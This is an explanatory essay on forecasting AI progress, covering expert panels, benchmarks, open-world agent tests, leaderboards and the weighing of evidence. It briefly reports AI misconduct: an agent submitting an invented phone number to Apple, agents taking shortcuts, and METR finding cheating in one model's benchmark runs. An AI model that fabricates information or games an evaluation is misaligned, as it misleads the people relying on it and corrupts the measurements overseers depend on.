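Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts were less surprised. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the experts an advantage of about 65 to 1. However, all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that would probably have missed all four. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, so the ratio isn't the strong evidence for the experts' judgement that it would be if the outcomes were independent.

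The participants were too optimistic about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted a 2024 price of $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Adjusting the hydrogen forecasts to assume faster progress, as the results on the AI questions would suggest, would have made them worse.

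Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Someone forecasting a benchmark should therefore start from its trend and then ask what the panel knows that the trend doesn't reflect.

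The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views of the distant future to trust. So far it can't, because participants' accuracy scores had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts (including computer scientists and economists), superforecasters, and the general public.

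The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists were asked to forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

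An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. That was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, but the time horizons of recent models had been doubling in a little over four months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had tested an early version of that model in March, so a model that nearly reached the year-end forecast already existed when the panel began answering. Todd, a panel member, had forecast six hours, about what the faster pace would give.

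The panel's longer-term forecast is hard to reconcile with its shorter-term one. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80% success in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the experts' two answers together imply that the doubling time will lengthen from seven months to more than two years. Some experts may well expect such a slowdown, and medians from two questions needn't match any one person's beliefs. But many people probably chose a date that sounded reasonable without working out the growth rate it required.

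Todd checked forecasts from earlier waves against results. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

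Like the early results of bets with deadlines, these comparisons exaggerate how often forecasters were too cautious, because by October a forecast for December could already have proved too low but not yet too high. For example, Todd expects his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. Even so, most of the panel missed by a very large margin when they expected a score below 32% and the actual score was 94%.

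Todd's explanation for his own errors probably applies to others. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read low benchmark scores too literally. When scores grow by multiples, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Wording has also caused problems for LEAP. An early wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match. The institute reported the experts' average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of panelists choosing a scenario is different from the probability of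 that scenario. A panelist who is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid would answer 23%, and so would one who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress that everyone will recognise. The institute then revised its description, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's eighth wave defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happens. Together, these forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). The experts' 75% point is 2065, which implies about a 60% chance by then, so the overall chance reaches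 50% between 2050 and 2065.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors it leaves

Suppose each respondent's date is wrong for two reasons. Part of the error is personal, such as a misreading of the question or an unusually bad week with a chatbot. The rest is shared, because everyone read the same news or saw the same out-of-date chart. If s is the shared error, σ is the typical size of the personal errors, and the personal errors are independent, then the typical error of an average of n people is

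√(s² + σ² ÷ n)

Averaging more people's forecasts shrinks the error particular to each person toward zero, but leaves the error they all share. If each kind of error is typically ten years, one person's forecast is typically wrong by 14 years and the average of 25 people's forecasts by 10.2. Averaging 2,778 forecasts reduces that only to 10.0. Large surveys are useful for learning what a profession thinks and for comparing groups within it, but people beyond the first few dozen add little accuracy to the forecast.

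In the tournament, the median forecast beat most individual forecasters by a wide margin, so many of their mistakes must have cancelled out. But experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress on the AI questions, and pooling the two groups would not have corrected that.

When forecasters herd, adjusting their forecasts towards what they think others believe, personal errors become shared ones, and the narrower spread makes the group look more certain than it should be. Forecasters who talk to each other may also converge because they exchange real information, so agreement alone doesn't show whether they herded. LEAP's experts have not all converged. In 2025, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

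### Do heavy users forecast differently?

People who work with the newest models every day seem to expect faster progress. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put similar questions to Anthropic's staff and to US adults for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

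*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports samples of 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 adults and says the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. If so, they disagree mainly about the rate of progress. That is surprising if the difference comes from staff using better models, since this should first change their view of what AI can do now. The staff also differ from the public in other ways. They chose to work in AI, many see unreleased research, and they have money at stake in its success.

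None of this evidence shows that heavy users forecast better. Nobody can score predictions for 2030 yet, and the tournament compared experts with superforecasters rather than frequent users with occasional ones. The experts' better results on AI could have come from using models, reading research or knowing how companies train models. A panel could separate these explanations by recording which models its members use and how often, then comparing their scores.

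### The case for panels

Panels preserve forecasts that would otherwise be lost. The tournament recorded every participant's probabilities before anyone knew the answers. The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance, so others can see how wrong they were. A commentator who wrote in 2022 that such a medal was "a long way off" could argue about what the phrase meant.

Asking the same people again also separates changes of mind from changes in who answers, which was not possible with the surveys of Anthropic's staff. LEAP asked twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved further, so they had not simply kept their earlier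 views.

A panel can also report a range of possibilities instead of a single date. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machine intelligence by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. The 2027 date matters more than the 2047 date to a government preparing for an early arrival. Constructing such a range takes judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves. AI Impacts averages them, so a combined chance of 10% could mean that everyone gives it 10%, or that a tenth of researchers are nearly certain and the rest think it almost impossible. Anyone using the figure needs to look at the individual answers to tell which.

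## Methods between personal testing and benchmarks

Several methods add new observations of what models can do, unlike panels and surveys, which only pool people's opinions about AI. These methods also keep some of the realism of the bookkeeper's own test. Researchers can document one realistic job thoroughly, a website can pool thousands of users' judgements, and a person working alone can give every new model the same private test.

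### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues recognise an open-world evaluation by five criteria, though a test needn't meet all of them:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users or services.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is only one task, or a handful.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
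- The evaluators rely mainly on reading the agent's logs, the step-by-step record of what it did, and not on an average score.

For a month-end close, an agent might get access to the firm's real bank account and email. The owner would type in the bank's security codes, and an accountant would later review everything the agent did.

The samples are small partly because each run is expensive, and partly because the evaluators want to know whether an agent can do a job at all. Finding that out may take only one run, if the agent has enough time and money and someone to deal with incidental obstacles, whereas measuring its average performance takes many. Nobody could provide that help across hundreds of benchmark tasks every time a new model came out.

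Kapoor and colleagues call their series of such tests CRUX. In the first, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. The paperwork includes security certificates, compliance forms and a privacy policy on a public web page. The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

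The agent made two errors. It lost track of login details that the team had given it, and a person had to step in. It also gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one, and the team discovered this only by reading the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluations of agents generally need this kind of reading, because an agent's reliability and safety depend on how it works and not only on the final result.

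People also stepped in four other times, but the team attributed these to Apple's rules or to faults in the set-up. One of the faults was a crash of the software that ran the agent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that not counting it against the agent was a judgement call.

The experiment cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked.

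The $25 is the more important figure for a forecaster. The team had spent about eight hours and $50 preparing the agent's computer and accounts, but a spammer would need to do that only once and could then submit apps cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warned Apple four weeks before publishing. But one success doesn't establish a success rate, and Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so nobody learned how the agent would handle a rejection. The reviewers also approved an app whose sound switch did nothing, so their approval is weak evidence of quality.

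### A compiler and three office tasks

Two experiments published a day apart in February 2026 gave very different impressions of AI. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system and passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. But the programs it produced were less efficient than those from GCC, a standard free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. It also relied partly on GCC to start Linux on ordinary PCs, and towards the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones.

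The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini put a lot of work into the tests that guided them. At one stage all 16 agents got stuck on the same bugs when compiling Linux and overwrote each other's fixes. He then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. This was possible only because a correct compiler already existed. The experiment is good evidence that agents can make progress for weeks on a project when a computer can check each step. It is much weaker evidence about a month-end close, because there is no finished set of accounts to compare against.

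Reactions to the compiler differed sharply. Some users complained that it failed on "hello world", the first program most beginners write. Chris Lattner, an expert on compilers, reviewed the code and, according to Willison, was generally impressed. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed partly because Carlini hadn't said clearly whether the project tested agents' ability to work for a long time or to produce usable software.

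Unlike most open-world evaluations, Carlini's project also provides some evidence about the rate of progress, because Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from three such descriptions, and improvements to the tests and surrounding software may account for some of the difference. Still, Carlini, who works at Anthropic, hadn't expected this result to be anywhere near possible so early in 2026.

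The other experiment required far fewer resources. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho describes trying to hand over three of his own work tasks to AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result, and he published forecasts of when AI would meet that standard.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even odds by |
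|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to correct | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

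Ho's failures are good evidence of what a well-informed office worker could get from AI that month with modest effort, though Ho says some other users would probably have got more out of the models. Carlini's experiment came closer to showing the best the models could do, since it had a far larger budget and much more expert preparation.

Ho's forecasts are useful partly because readers can check the reasoning. He cites an estimate that time horizons for work in graphical interfaces were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures but also doubled about twice a year. A five-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then correspond to 3 to 7.5 minutes of work in a graphical interface. Moving an article takes Ho two hours, so reaching that horizon would take another 4 to 5.3 doublings, or about 2 to 2.7 years. That gives a date in 2028, which agrees with his forecast.

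Ho expected models to manage tasks about a day long by December, and thought the website job would take a person several days. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, so the same reasoning would now support a chance well above 10%. But none of the six models in Epoch AI's own November trial met Epoch's standard for employees, which is a reason for caution.

### Agents and unpublished research questions

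An agent with internet access may find a solution online instead of working one out, and more solutions appear there every year. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in the second CRUX experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main question from each of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

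The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had read the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. They began with ideas that the reviewers found reasonable, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the team tried on one of the questions, failed in similar ways, although it used up its budget in just over two days.

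Before the experiment, the team asked twelve of its collaborators what they expected. They knew how the agents would work but not which questions they would get.

| Possible outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A paper worth at least a weak acceptance | Median chance of 30% | No |
| Some findings of interest to the original researchers | Median chance of 60% | Yes |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take | 10 of 12 expected this | Yes |
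| Technical errors that the agent couldn't get past | 9 of 11 expected this | No |
| Cherry-picked results | 7 of 11 expected this | No |

Most of the collaborators had been too pessimistic about the agents' engineering.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team, which chose the papers and interpreted the logs, is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's shorter account, reports that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs and would like people who disagree with it to join the core team in future. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest models, and newer ones have come out since August.

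AI reviewers would be cheaper, but extra reviews don't enlarge the sample of papers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models each reviewed five AI-written papers twice. The study describes the 20 results as repeated assessments of five papers and warns that nobody has calibrated them against human decisions. In the CRUX experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the human experts rejected outright.

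Unlike the bookkeeper's informal test, an open-world evaluation includes enough detail for other people to dispute its conclusion. The sample is still tiny, and the result depends heavily on who chose the task. It is also a poor way to rank models, because results may vary more between runs of one model than between two models.

### Leaderboards of users' preferences

A preference leaderboard has far more cases. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), a visitor types a request, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence the choice as it can in an informal test.

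The site converts votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If A is rated 1,500 and B 1,400, A should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of the votes between them. If C is rated 1,300, A should beat it 76% of the time, even if no visitor has compared the two. The site can therefore rank many models without testing every pair.

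Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, since adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged. The bookkeeper therefore can't tell from a high rating whether a model is good enough for her accounts. A model may win 64% of votes against a rival even if both usually get reconciliations wrong.

A single rating can also hide disagreement between voters. In simulated comparisons by Itzhak and colleagues, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller model 3% of the time under a beginner's preferences and 91% of the time under an advanced developer's. If each group cast half of the votes, GPT-5.1 would win 47% of the time and be rated 21 points below the smaller model. The two models would look nearly equal on the leaderboard, although each group strongly preferred a different one.

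Companies can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies had tested many versions of their models privately on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates quality even when all the versions are equally good. If luck typically moves each score by 10 points, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average.

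The site's operators replied that any developer could test models privately, and that new votes after a model's release would correct a lucky score. New votes remove the luck, but a company still gains from picking the version that best suits voters' tastes. Meta's highly ranked entry was a version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. In an experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on similar questions. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. But if they are right, part of any rise in the top rating comes from companies learning what voters like.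 The ratings can help a forecaster predict which chatbot people will enjoy using, but they are much weaker evidence of how soon one will be able to do a bookkeeper's job.

### A private test set

The bookkeeper can test models on the work she cares about by saving a set of tasks and giving the same ones to each new model. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, ezyang explains how a programmer can build such a set during ordinary work. When a leading model fails a request on its first try, ezyang considers saving the request and a small program that checks the answer. The idea came from Carlini, who had turned past conversations with models into nearly 100 tests.

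Saving only failures makes later models look better than they are. Suppose a model has an even chance of success on every task. The tasks it happens to fail go into the set, so its recorded score is zero, but it would pass about half of them on a second try. A new model that is no better would therefore appear to raise the score from 0% to about 50%. This does little harm to ezyang, who mainly wants to compare models and prompts. A forecaster should run the old model again once the set is complete and include some tasks that it passed, to see whether new models get worse at anything.

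The bookkeeper might save 20 tasks, including reconciliations from different months, a ledger with no errors and a few vague requests from the owner. She would keep the original files, her exact wording, the correct answers and the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a new model passes five tasks that the old one failed, but fails one that the old one passed. If the models were equally good, each of those six differences would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The new model may well be better, but she would need more tasks or more runs to be confident.

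Repeated runs help separate a model's tendencies from chance. In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Ethan Mollick describes asking several models to rate a dubious business idea, delivering guacamole by drone, ten times each. Each model's ratings were fairly stable, but some models consistently rated the idea three or four points out of ten higher than others did. A company that asked only one model for advice wouldn't have noticed the difference.

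ezyang favours publishing personal tests so that AI companies can see what users need and improve their models accordingly. For a forecaster, that would spoil the test, because a company could train on those very tasks. Even an unpublished test isn't completely private, since the company running the model receives the questions, so the bookkeeper should at least opt out of having her data used for training.

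A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. Mollick used to ask image models for an otter on a plane, but had to move on to a stranger prompt about a 1960s band and a swarm of otters. Willison wrote in February 2026 that he was struggling to find tasks that the newest models could do and their predecessors couldn't. Changing the tasks makes the test useful again, but the new results are no longer comparable with earlier ones. The bookkeeper can reduce this problem by including some tasks from the start that are far too hard for current models, and by running at least one model on both the old and new sets.

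Before testing each model, the bookkeeper should write down the probability that it will pass each task. A handful of predictions isn't enough to judge a forecaster. If the outcomes are independent, Ho's probabilities imply a 77% chance that AI will fail all three of his tasks this year. A forecaster who gave each task a 1% chance of success would put the chance of three failures at 97%. Three failures would favour the more sceptical forecaster by only about 1.3 to 1. With 20 tasks and four new models a year, the bookkeeper would have 80 predictions a year to check, although predictions about the same model would often be right or wrong together.

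Her written record would prevent her from changing the questions or misremembering what she had expected. It would still reflect one person's standards and one firm's books, so it would be better evidence about when AI could do her job than about when it could do bookkeeping in general.

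## How to combine evidence that disagrees

Suppose the bookkeeper has three kinds of evidence about when an AI system will do her month-end close unaided. In her own test, the newest model got one month out of five right. The top score on the public accounting benchmark has risen by 15 points since July. Many people in her social media feed say AI already closes the books at their firms. If she relies on whatever she saw last, her forecast will change every week. The five steps below let her use all three kinds of evidence and require only a calculator.

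### Step 1: Check that the sources concern the same question

The bookkeeper's test and the benchmark conflict less than they seem to. She counted the months that the model got entirely right, while the benchmark's headline score is the share of grading criteria a model meets. A model can meet more than half of the criteria and still get few tasks entirely right, so one success in five is compatible with the benchmark. The 15-point rise concerns the rate of progress, which her single round of testing can't show. She should note beside each piece of evidence whether it bears on the level, the rate or the threshold, which version of the model it describes, and whether it shows that model at its best or in typical use.

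Sources can appear to disagree because their evidence was collected at different times. METR observes that surveys have tended to find larger productivity gains from AI than field experiments have. But most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when AI could do far more on its own. Part of the gap may therefore reflect improvements in AI rather than exaggeration in the surveys.

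Vague terms cause similar confusion. Redwood Research adds a third reading of Anthropic's fourfold uplift to the two described earlier, in which AI helps as much as having four times as many staff. It considers a larger workforce much less useful than a faster one. It also warns against reading "AI does 90% of the work" as a tenfold speedup, since people may spend a lot of time learning enough to direct the AI. Two people who estimate uplift at 4 and 1.5 may disagree only about what "uplift" means.

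### Step 2: Add up bias and random error

Once the sources concern the same question, the bookkeeper can compare how far off each is likely to be. Statisticians do this with

expected squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance is the square of the typical random error.

METR's first trial with programmers had 16 participants, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, which implies a random error of about 9 percentage points. A survey of several hundred similar programmers might have a random error of 2 points. But the trial's participants misjudged AI's effect by about 40 points, and if the survey's respondents did the same, its typical error would be just over 40 points (√(40² + 2²)). If the trial was unbiased, it would be far more accurate than the survey. The survey would do better only if its bias were below about 9 points.

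The comparison can also favour the biased source. Suppose the bookkeeper is estimating the share of her firm's months that a model would close correctly, and the true share is about half. Her estimate is unbiased because she tests the model on her own books. The benchmark has 160 tasks, but suppose its tidier files put its result 15 points off for a firm like hers.

| Source | Bias | Random error | Typical total error |
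|---|---|---|---|
| Her own test, 5 months | 0 | 22 points | 22 points |
| Her own test, 11 months | 0 | 15 points | 15 points |
| Her own test, 20 months | 0 | 11 points | 11 points |
| Benchmark, 160 tasks | 15 points | 4 points | 15.5 points |

With five months of books she should trust the benchmark more, and with 20 she should trust her own test more. She can also combine them. If her test is unbiased and its luck has nothing to do with the benchmark's errors, the best weight for her own test is

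benchmark's squared error ÷ (benchmark's squared error + test's squared error)

With 11 months of books, this gives each source about half the weight, and the typical error of the combined estimate falls to 11 points.

The figure for bias is the weak part of this step. If the bookkeeper knew the benchmark's bias exactly, she could subtract it, but usually she can only guess its likely size from past cases in which someone later learned the truth. Biases also change. If TFD's rough correction of METR's second experiment is right, the missing jobs and programmers biased that experiment by 14 points, more than the random error in the first trial.

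### Step 3: Ask how much likelier the evidence is under each hypothesis

To decide how far a new observation should move her forecast, the bookkeeper can compare two hypotheses and multiply:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if progress is fast ÷ chance if progress is slow)

Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 1. Before trying a new model on a company's March accounts, she judges that it has a 40% chance of closing them without an error if progress is fast, and a 10% chance if progress is slow. The model succeeds. Success was four times as likely under fast progress, so her odds in favor of fast progress become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

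The next week the same model gets a very simple bank statement wrong. She thinks the chance of such a failure was 10% if progress is fast and 20% if progress is slow. The ratio is one half, so her odds of fast progress fall to 2 to 1, or 67%.

The failure was more surprising than the success. Based on her beliefs just before each event, she gave the success a 25% probability and the failure only 12%. But the success changed her beliefs more, because its probability differed more between the hypotheses. A bizarre mistake that is about equally likely under both hypotheses should hardly change her forecast, however widely people share it.

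The same arithmetic applies when evidence is absent. If the model had failed on the March accounts, her probability of fast progress would have dropped from 50% to 40%. Success would raise it to 80%, but she gave success only a 25% chance, so the expected change was zero. The AI Futures Project applied this reasoning to researchers at AI companies who say that automated research is coming soon. If nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one will exist by then. So the fact that some do expect one must count slightly in favour of that forecast, though the group calls this evidence far from conclusive.

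Selection effects change the same ratio. If the bookkeeper reads that AI closed the March accounts at another firm, she needs to know how many firms tried. If 50 firms tried independently, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 99.5%. She would almost certainly have read such a story even if progress were slow, so it should barely change her odds.

Greenblatt's published forecasts moved in both directions within a year. In August 2025, after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt extended a trend with a 170-day doubling time and projected that AI was four years from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. Greenblatt then roughly halved the estimated chance of AI fully automating AI research within three years. By April 2026, when Redwood Research published a further essay by Greenblatt, Greenblatt had raised the estimated chance of full automation by the end of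 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% because AI had succeeded at huge programming tasks. That change implies the new evidence was up to 2.4 times as likely if full automation was coming by then as if it wasn't.

A forecaster whose revisions all go the same way probably made the early ones too small, so reversing direction like this isn't a fault. But Greenblatt called these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", so part of the change may have been noise in one person's judgement.

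### Step 4: Discount reports that share a source

The posts in the bookkeeper's feed aren't independent. Many of their writers use the same model, watched the same demonstration or repeat each other. If n reports are equally noisy and every pair has a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho), then their average is only as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. With 100 posts and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.

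| Number of reports | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Any number of reports whose errors have correlation ρ counts as at most 1 ÷ ρ independent reports. In the earlier survey example, the respondents' shared and personal errors were equal in size, so the correlation is 0.5 and even thousands of respondents count as no more than two independent ones.

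Ignoring the correlation greatly overstates the odds calculated in step 3. Suppose each post is 1.5 times as likely under fast progress as under slow. Multiplying 100 such ratios gives odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of fast progress. If the posts count as 3.3 independent reports, the odds are about 4 to 1.

Nobody can measure the correlation between a hundred posts, but even a rough guess is much better than treating it as zero. The bookkeeper can make that guess by asking how many different models and kinds of work the posts cover, and how many original sources they come from. One report from a dentist's office about an unfamiliar product may be worth more to her than another 50 from programmers who use Claude Code.

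Groups that seem very different can also share an error. In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders had mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. A reader who allowed six to 18 months for what they promised within six would have done well. Adding a source that errs in the opposite direction can improve an average more than adding another that shares the existing bias. But company leaders profit from optimism, and optimistic forecasts from anyone would have looked good over a period when AI progressed so fast.

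### Step 5: Write down in advance what would change the forecast

The chances in step 3 can be trusted only if the forecaster chooses them before seeing the result. Afterwards, almost anyone can find reasons why a success was bound to happen or why a failure doesn't matter. The bookkeeper might write that she will move her date a year earlier if the next model closes at least four of five test months correctly, and three months later otherwise. She can check this plan for bias by weighting each change by its probability. If she gives the model a 20% chance of passing, the expected changes are 0.2 × 12 months earlier and 0.8 × 3 months later, which cancel out. If she would move the date earlier after either result, she should move it now.

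Some forecasters already state how far a particular result would change their forecasts. The Redwood Research essay on Claude Mythos Preview stated how far its author's forecasts for an Automated Coder and a later milestone would shorten if a fourfold uplift at Anthropic were proved. The median wait for the later milestone would fall from five years to two and a half. The author also guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their forecasts if uplift proved lower than they believed. Research money is well spent on measurements that people on both sides expect would change their minds.

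In the spring of 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project what evidence would change its forecasts. One answer was that clear superexponential growth in METR's time horizons would shorten the forecasts a great deal. Another was that a solid trend in programmers' uplift would be a significantly better guide than time horizons, and that revenue might also work. In August, the group added methods based on uplift and revenue. Because it had named both beforehand, there is less reason to suspect that it chose them because they gave the dates it wanted.

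### Do rules beat experts?

Several of these steps replace judgement with arithmetic, and psychologists have studied whether that helps. In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl asked whether an expert weighing the facts of a case predicts better than a rule that combines them the same way every time. According to the review *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Meehl made this a central question of applied psychology. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) counts about 20 comparisons that predate the book, and in all of them the rule did at least as well as the experts.

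The earliest study, from Illinois in 1928, covered 3,000 prisoners released on parole. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each man were favourable, such as the nature of his crime and his previous offences. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

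Later research mostly supported this. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The figures most favourable to rules, 47% and 6%, match Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of this work, which counted 64 studies for rules, 8 for experts and 64 near-ties. Even on the least favourable figures, rules won about twice as often. Rules are usually cheaper too, which is a reason to use them when the two are about equally accurate.

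In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the rule used, and more. Their experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the rule. They did worse relative to the rule when the evidence included interviews, which are probably the closest parallel to hands-on testing. People may give too much weight to a vivid conversation with a patient or a chatbot.

A parole board sees thousands of similar cases and learns within a few years how each turned out, whereas a forecaster of AI has only one history and can't yet fit a rule to the outcomes for 2030. But a rule can help without being fitted to outcomes. Burgess gave every fact the same weight. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, Wittman set the weights by judgement, and many of the 30 items in the scale were themselves the impressions of hospital staff. The scale identified 90% of the patients who went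 into remission, and the psychiatrists identified 52%. So the bookkeeper could keep her impressions and still use a rule, for example by rating from 1 to 5 how well each new model handles vague requests and giving that rating the same weight every time.

### Rare facts that should override a rule

Meehl also described when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which does not account for broken legs because they are rare.

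In AI forecasting, such a fact might be a government ban on training larger models, or proof that a benchmark's answers had leaked. The cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs was another, because nobody could have learned of it from the score alone.

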